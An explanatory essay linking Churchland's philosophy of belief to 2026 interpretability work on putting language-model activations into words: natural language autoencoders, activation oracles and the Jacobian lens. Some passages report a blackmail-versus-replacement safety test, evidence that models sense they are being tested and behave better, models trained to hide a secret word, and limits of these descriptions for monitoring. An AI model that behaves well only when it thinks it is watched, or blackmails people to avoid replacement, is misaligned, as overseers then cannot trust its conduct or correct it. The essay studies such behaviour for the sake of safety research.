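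However, only the exact text is closed here, and belief ascriptions describe only its meaning. "The party starts at five" and "Five o'clock is when the party begins" would give the agent the same belief. Haller and colleagues found that models' internal representations differ between such rewordings. If models' responses differ too, two agents with all the same beliefs may act differently. A researcher could measure how much this matters by rewording an agent's whole memory and running the same day again many times. If the agent still holds its party about as often, invites the same people and makes the same kinds of plans, the ascriptions capture nearly everything in its memory that affects what it does.

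## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words?

The agents in Smallville keep their memories in English, so anyone can read them. Activation vectors are much harder to read, and a probe tests them for only one thing, chosen in advance. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method that turns a vector into a paragraph of English without anyone choosing what to look for. The method also turns the paragraph back into a vector, and comparing this with the original gives a rough measure of how much of the state the words conveyed. In 1981, Churchland could only suppose that sentences carry some information about inner states and leave out most of it.

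### From a vector to English and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use English text as the compressed version. Their method works like this:

1. The researchers run some text through the model they want to study. They record the activation vector for one word, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
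2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this vector in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, with an instruction to describe it. It writes a few short passages, which come to fewer than 500 word-pieces in all.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces a vector.
4. The researchers measure the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. They adjust the reconstructor to make this distance smaller, and they reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small distances.

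The pair can be trained without anyone knowing what a vector means, because the right answer for the reconstructor is the vector itself. But reconstruction doesn't require the description to make sense to a human reader. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries of the text before each vector. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to this style. The descriptions therefore began as one model's guesses about what another model would find important, and we shouldn't read much into the fact that they sound like reports of thoughts.

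The pair could also have developed a private code, in which the choice of words gave the reconstructor information beyond their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and reordering their passages. These changes made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean. That supports Churchland's claim that sentences carry information about inner states.

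Anthropic was studying its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because they can't record Claude's activations. However, the company released its code and some trained pairs for open models, which other researchers have begun to test.

### Scoring the reconstruction

The researchers score a pair by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − (average squared distance from the original vectors to the rebuilt ones) / (average squared distance from the original vectors to their mean).

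The denominator is the error from always guessing the mean vector, regardless of the description. A pair that does no better than this scores 0, and a pair that rebuilds every vector perfectly scores 1.

Suppose a model has only four possible activations, each with two numbers. The first number is 3 if the text is about the weather and −3 if it is about football. The second is 1 if the model is about to answer "yes" and −1 if it is about to answer "no". One verbaliser mentions only the topic, and another mentions only the coming answer:

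| | Original | Rebuilt from the topic | Rebuilt from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weather, yes** | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Weather, no** | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, −1) |
| **Football, yes** | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Football, no** | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) |

The mean of the original vectors is (0, 0), and each vector is at a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from it. Descriptions of the topic leave a squared error of 1, so their FVE is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Descriptions of the answer leave a squared error of 9, so their FVE is 0.1. Yet only the second verbaliser's descriptions give any information about what the model is about to do, and they specify it exactly.

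Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained pairs of verbalisers and reconstructors on three Claude models, and report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the pairs they evaluated. Some of the other 20 to 40% of the variance may still be expressible in language, because the score also depends on how good the verbaliser and reconstructor are. After the first stage of training, on summaries alone, scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4. They then rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, a day and a half of further training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

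The length limit also matters, because with unlimited space a verbaliser could write out every number in the vector. If it can choose from 100,000 word-pieces, a description of 500 pieces can carry at most about 8,300 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 65,500 bits at 16 bits per number. Most vectors therefore could not be reconstructed exactly from their descriptions, however good the pair was. But like Churchland's figures for the corpus callosum, these are capacities, and we can't tell from them how much of what matters is lost.

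The score can also be too high. The reconstructor is a copy of part of the model, so a verbaliser could help it recreate a state by quoting the text that caused the state. Similarly, we could specify Ann's brain state as the one she gets into when she hears rain on the roof. A perfect copy of Ann could use this to get into the same state, but a neuroscientist would learn nothing about how that state works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser sometimes quoted the text word for word, though the texts were too long for it to quote in full.

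Variance is also a poor guide to importance in language models, as it is in brain recordings. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small, a much older and simpler model, on sentences in which one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the other. Fifteen features of its activations that responded to particular names explained 31% of the variance. When Munigety removed all fifteen, the model still got 98% of the answers right. This is one small experiment with a different way of splitting up activations, but it shows that a description could account for much of the variance by mentioning things the model doesn't need for its task.

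Churchland thought that sentences reflect only a narrow part of the inner state. The reconstruction scores count against this, at least for language models, because a paragraph of English seems to convey more than that about a vector. But the verbaliser was specially trained and writes far more than the single sentence Churchland had in mind. His claim that sentences miss the dynamics is about what happens next, so reconstruction scores can't settle it. To test that claim, researchers have to intervene and see what the model does.

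### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before it began the second line.

To check, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and gave both versions to the reconstructor. They subtracted one rebuilt vector from the other to get a direction from rabbit to mouse, then added a multiple of it to the model's actual vector at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half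 the time, and some of the new lines were odd, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The push might have made the model more likely to write the word "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told the model in its instructions it would get a reward for even numbers, and then a user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a vector from the instructions, and pushed the model's vector in the corresponding direction. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not mention giving an odd answer, so it must have changed something the model uses to choose between odd and even. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers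 could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

They take this result as evidence that the description captured a belief the model had about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the weaker conclusion that the state clearly affects the choice but could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of output. The same push would work in either case, and they are right that one experiment can't tell these apart. Ann's belief that it is raining makes her take an umbrella, and it would also make her close the windows and bring in the washing. A researcher could test whether the model's state has similarly varied effects, for instance by pushing its vector towards "penalty" and then asking which numbers it would advise someone else to choose.

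In a stricter version of the rhyme experiment, the researchers replaced the original vector, rather than pushing it, with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. Perhaps Opus 4.6 spreads its plan over the vectors for several words, or uses it mainly at another layer. Either way, a single vector is only part of the model's state, and the scores of 0.6 to 0.8 apply only to that part.

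In these experiments, researchers changed a few words in a description and used the difference to change what the model did, so the words must correspond to something that affects its behaviour. This differs from Churchland's comparison of sentences to shadows on a wall, since changing a shadow does not move the object that casts it. The result is still far from a closed description, in which the words would be enough to predict what comes next. One could test for that by replacing the vectors throughout a text with versions rebuilt from *unedited* descriptions. If the model behaved much as before, the descriptions would have kept most of the information its behaviour depends on.

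### A white jacket that nobody wore

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from the rabbit couplet, where the description included "Wearing my white jacket" although nothing like that appears in the prompt.

The invented details are usually related to the text. When the text was about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser wrongly claimed that it referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction scores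 improved.

One possible explanation is that the vector contains the theme but not the detail, and that the verbaliser, which has learned to write in specific terms, adds a detail that fits. People did something similar when they gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had rejected. If so, the extra precision comes from the language, not the state. An ascription can add precision in the same way. If Ann has only a vague sense that the weather is bad, saying that she believes it is raining makes her state sound more definite than it is.

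Anthropic advises researchers to read the descriptions for their themes and to check them by other methods. This worked well when researchers investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before anything in the question that might suggest it, so the verbaliser could not have got this by quoting the question. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

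### Does the model believe that it is being tested?

Anthropic also uses the method to look for beliefs that its models don't mention. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and wrote nothing to suggest it suspected a test. But a description of one of its vectors included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

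To count such cases, the researchers took 50 random words from each response and generated a description for each word. They counted a response as aware of being tested if any of its descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware on 26% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The figure fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's vectors towards a direction for being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

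These checks make it hard to believe that the descriptions are unrelated to the model's state. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would pass all of them. The evidence doesn't yet distinguish such a state from the more specific belief we ascribe when we say "the model believes that it is being tested". We also can't treat the percentages as degrees of belief, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn. In the blackmail test, the model openly wrote that it might be in a test in more responses than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 random words often missed the relevant passage.

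### Finding a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to using reconstruction as a test of whether a description is true. They imagine describing a vector as active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right region of the space. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

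In the four-vector example, the verbaliser could write "football" for every text about the weather and "weather" for every text about football. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the pair would still score 0.9, though every description would be false. The score would not prevent this swap, but training on summaries makes it very unlikely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of a description's claims affects reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, the reconstruction usually got worse by a larger amount if the claim was true than if it was false. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect this if the reconstructor responds to how near a claim is to the subject, since true claims about a text are, on average, the nearest. They add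 that all the deleted claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar worry on one of the released pairs, trained on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who uses these descriptions to monitor a model needs to tell a true description of a vector from a false one. Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of this person, turning each description into a vector and choosing the description whose vector was closest in direction to the original. This should be an easy test, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and the comparison uses the original vector, which a human reader would not have.

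The first comparison set the verbaliser's account of each of 40 conversations against accounts of eight other conversations. The correct account won all 320 times. The second comparison, over 35 conversations, set the correct account against copies with one claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright". The correct account won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

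Denamganaï's measurements help explain the difference. Even with the right account, the rebuilt vector points about 22 degrees away from the original. Changing one word moves the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. A small shift in that direction barely increases a large error, so a false claim added just 0.06 degrees on average, while an account of another conversation added nearly 24. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth.

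The experiment covers only one small model, and only claims that can be checked against the conversation. Denamganaï also has to assume that the verbaliser's original account is true. Verbalisers often invent details, so some claims may have been false before they were altered, and changing one false claim into another would pull the result towards 50%. Still, there would have to be many such cases for a strong ability to produce a result of only 60.2%.

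This matters for belief ascriptions because two ascriptions often differ by a single word. Believing that the match is on and believing that it is off lead to different behaviour, although the two descriptions are almost identical. A score that mostly rewards getting the subject right can't show which description is true. Šekrst and Geld suggest a better check, which is to edit the disputed clause, turn the edit into a change in the model's internal state, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause predicts. The reconstructor then helps to test the description instead of certifying it.

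### The oracle that missed the secret word

A verbaliser can also leave out important information in the vector. The clearest evidence comes from activation oracles, a related tool that Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed in 2025. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as which language a text is in.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of the open model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each version had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and learned to give clues without saying it. An oracle trained on the ordinary model did well at finding the words, naming them 94% of the time in the condition with the clearest results.

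An oracle's success rate fell to 35% when it trained on activations from the same model it had to read. Oracles that had trained on models with *different* secret words succeeded 71% of the time, so training on the modified models did some general harm, but each oracle was especially bad at identifying the secret word of the model it had trained on. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse.

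A probe applied to the oracle's own activations could still identify the missing word far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the effects of training in some of the oracle's middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answers again. So the oracle contained the information but had learned not to report it. One possible reason is that a concept present in every training example doesn't help distinguish one example from another.

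The experiment used one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. But it shows that a concept can be present even when the oracle doesn't report it. Natural language autoencoders may fail to explain some of the variance for a similar reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information is unverbalisable. For example, a model might have a hidden trigger that other methods can detect in its activations but it can't put into words. We couldn't tell from the description alone whether information was missing for this reason or because of an ordinary blind spot.

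### Words that a model is ready to say

Verbalisers and oracles are separate models, so there is always a question of whether a description comes from the reader or from the state. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also at Anthropic and also working with Claude, avoid this by using the studied model's own route from activation to speech. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. They build it in three steps:

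1. Calculate how a tiny change to an activation at some layer would change the vectors in the final layer, both for the same word and for every later word in the text.
2. Average these effects over many positions in a thousand texts.
3. Combine the average with the model's last stage, which turns a final vector into a score for every word-piece in its vocabulary.

The result is a direction for each word-piece at each layer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and raising the first by 0.1 raises the score for "rabbit" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The rates of change are 3 and 1, which average 2. If the average rate for the second number is −1, the direction for "rabbit" is (2, −1). Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation (3, 1) then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 for "rabbit". If the direction for "mouse" is (−1, 2), the same activation scores −1 for "mouse". Averaging over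 many texts picks out words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, and not just words it is about to output in one text.

Each score is a one-dimensional projection of the activation, like a probe's score, but the direction comes from how the model itself turns activations into words, not from labeled sentences. This closely resembles the "compound lens" that Churchland imagined in the brain's language areas. The main difference is that the later layers transform activations in a more complicated way than any fixed table of averages can, so the Jacobian lens only approximates what they do.

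The words the lens finds are often in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared among the lens's top words. When the model read code containing a mistake, the lens showed that the model had detected it. The readings make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next word.

To measure how much of the model's activity is verbalisable in this sense, Gurnee and colleagues count only combinations of a few words' directions, each with a positive weight. Without a limit on the number of words, some combination might match every activation exactly, because the vocabulary has more word-pieces than an activation has numbers. They admit that this limit is somewhat arbitrary, and any figure for the verbalisable share depends on it. On their definition, most of the features that the model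 represents lie outside that share.

They then suppressed the verbalisable part. The model could still write fluently, make sense of its input and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it couldn't write down the steps. In safety tests, the verbalisable part sometimes included words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. This is some of the evidence we were missing that a model believes it is in a test, because people who think they are being tested also tend to behave better.

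Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They did not train it to behave differently when uninterrupted, but its behaviour improved then too. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the verbalisable part of the model's internal state, and removing them undid most of the improvement. So what the model was ready to say about its behaviour also helped to guide that behaviour.

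The researchers compare this to global workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others have developed as a theory of the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues find a similar division of labour in Claude but a different architecture. For example, information circulates in loops in the brain's workspace but passes through the model's layers in one direction. We therefore can't assume that what holds for the verbalisable part of a language model also holds for Ann.

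For language models, the results partly support both sides of the argument about Churchland. The model can write and draw simple inferences without the verbalisable part, so a description of that part alone would miss much of the dynamics. But the model's harder reasoning depends on the verbalisable part. To find out whether this reasoning has a nearly closed description in words, researchers would need to do the opposite experiment, keeping the verbalisable part fixed while varying the rest, and see whether the model still reached the same conclusions.

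Even then, a list of words is not a belief, because it doesn't show how the model combines them. The lens also can't read most phrases. When Llama-3.1-8B has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the lens finds "black" but not "black hole". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the lens by having the model generate phrases that begin with the words the lens finds, and then comparing each phrase with the original activation. They tested this on 2,400 sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it. Averaged over five open models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of the sentences. When they manually added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time in every model. So most failures occurred because the model didn't generate the right phrase,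 not because the phrase was missing from the activation.

In one of their examples, a model is given two versions of a puzzle about people's ages, one consistent and one self-contradictory. Its answer to both is that Noor is the youngest. The method finds "youngest person" while the model processes the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" while it processes the other. Someone who saw only the answers would ascribe the same belief to the model both times, and would not expect its answers to differ if it were later asked whether each version made sense.
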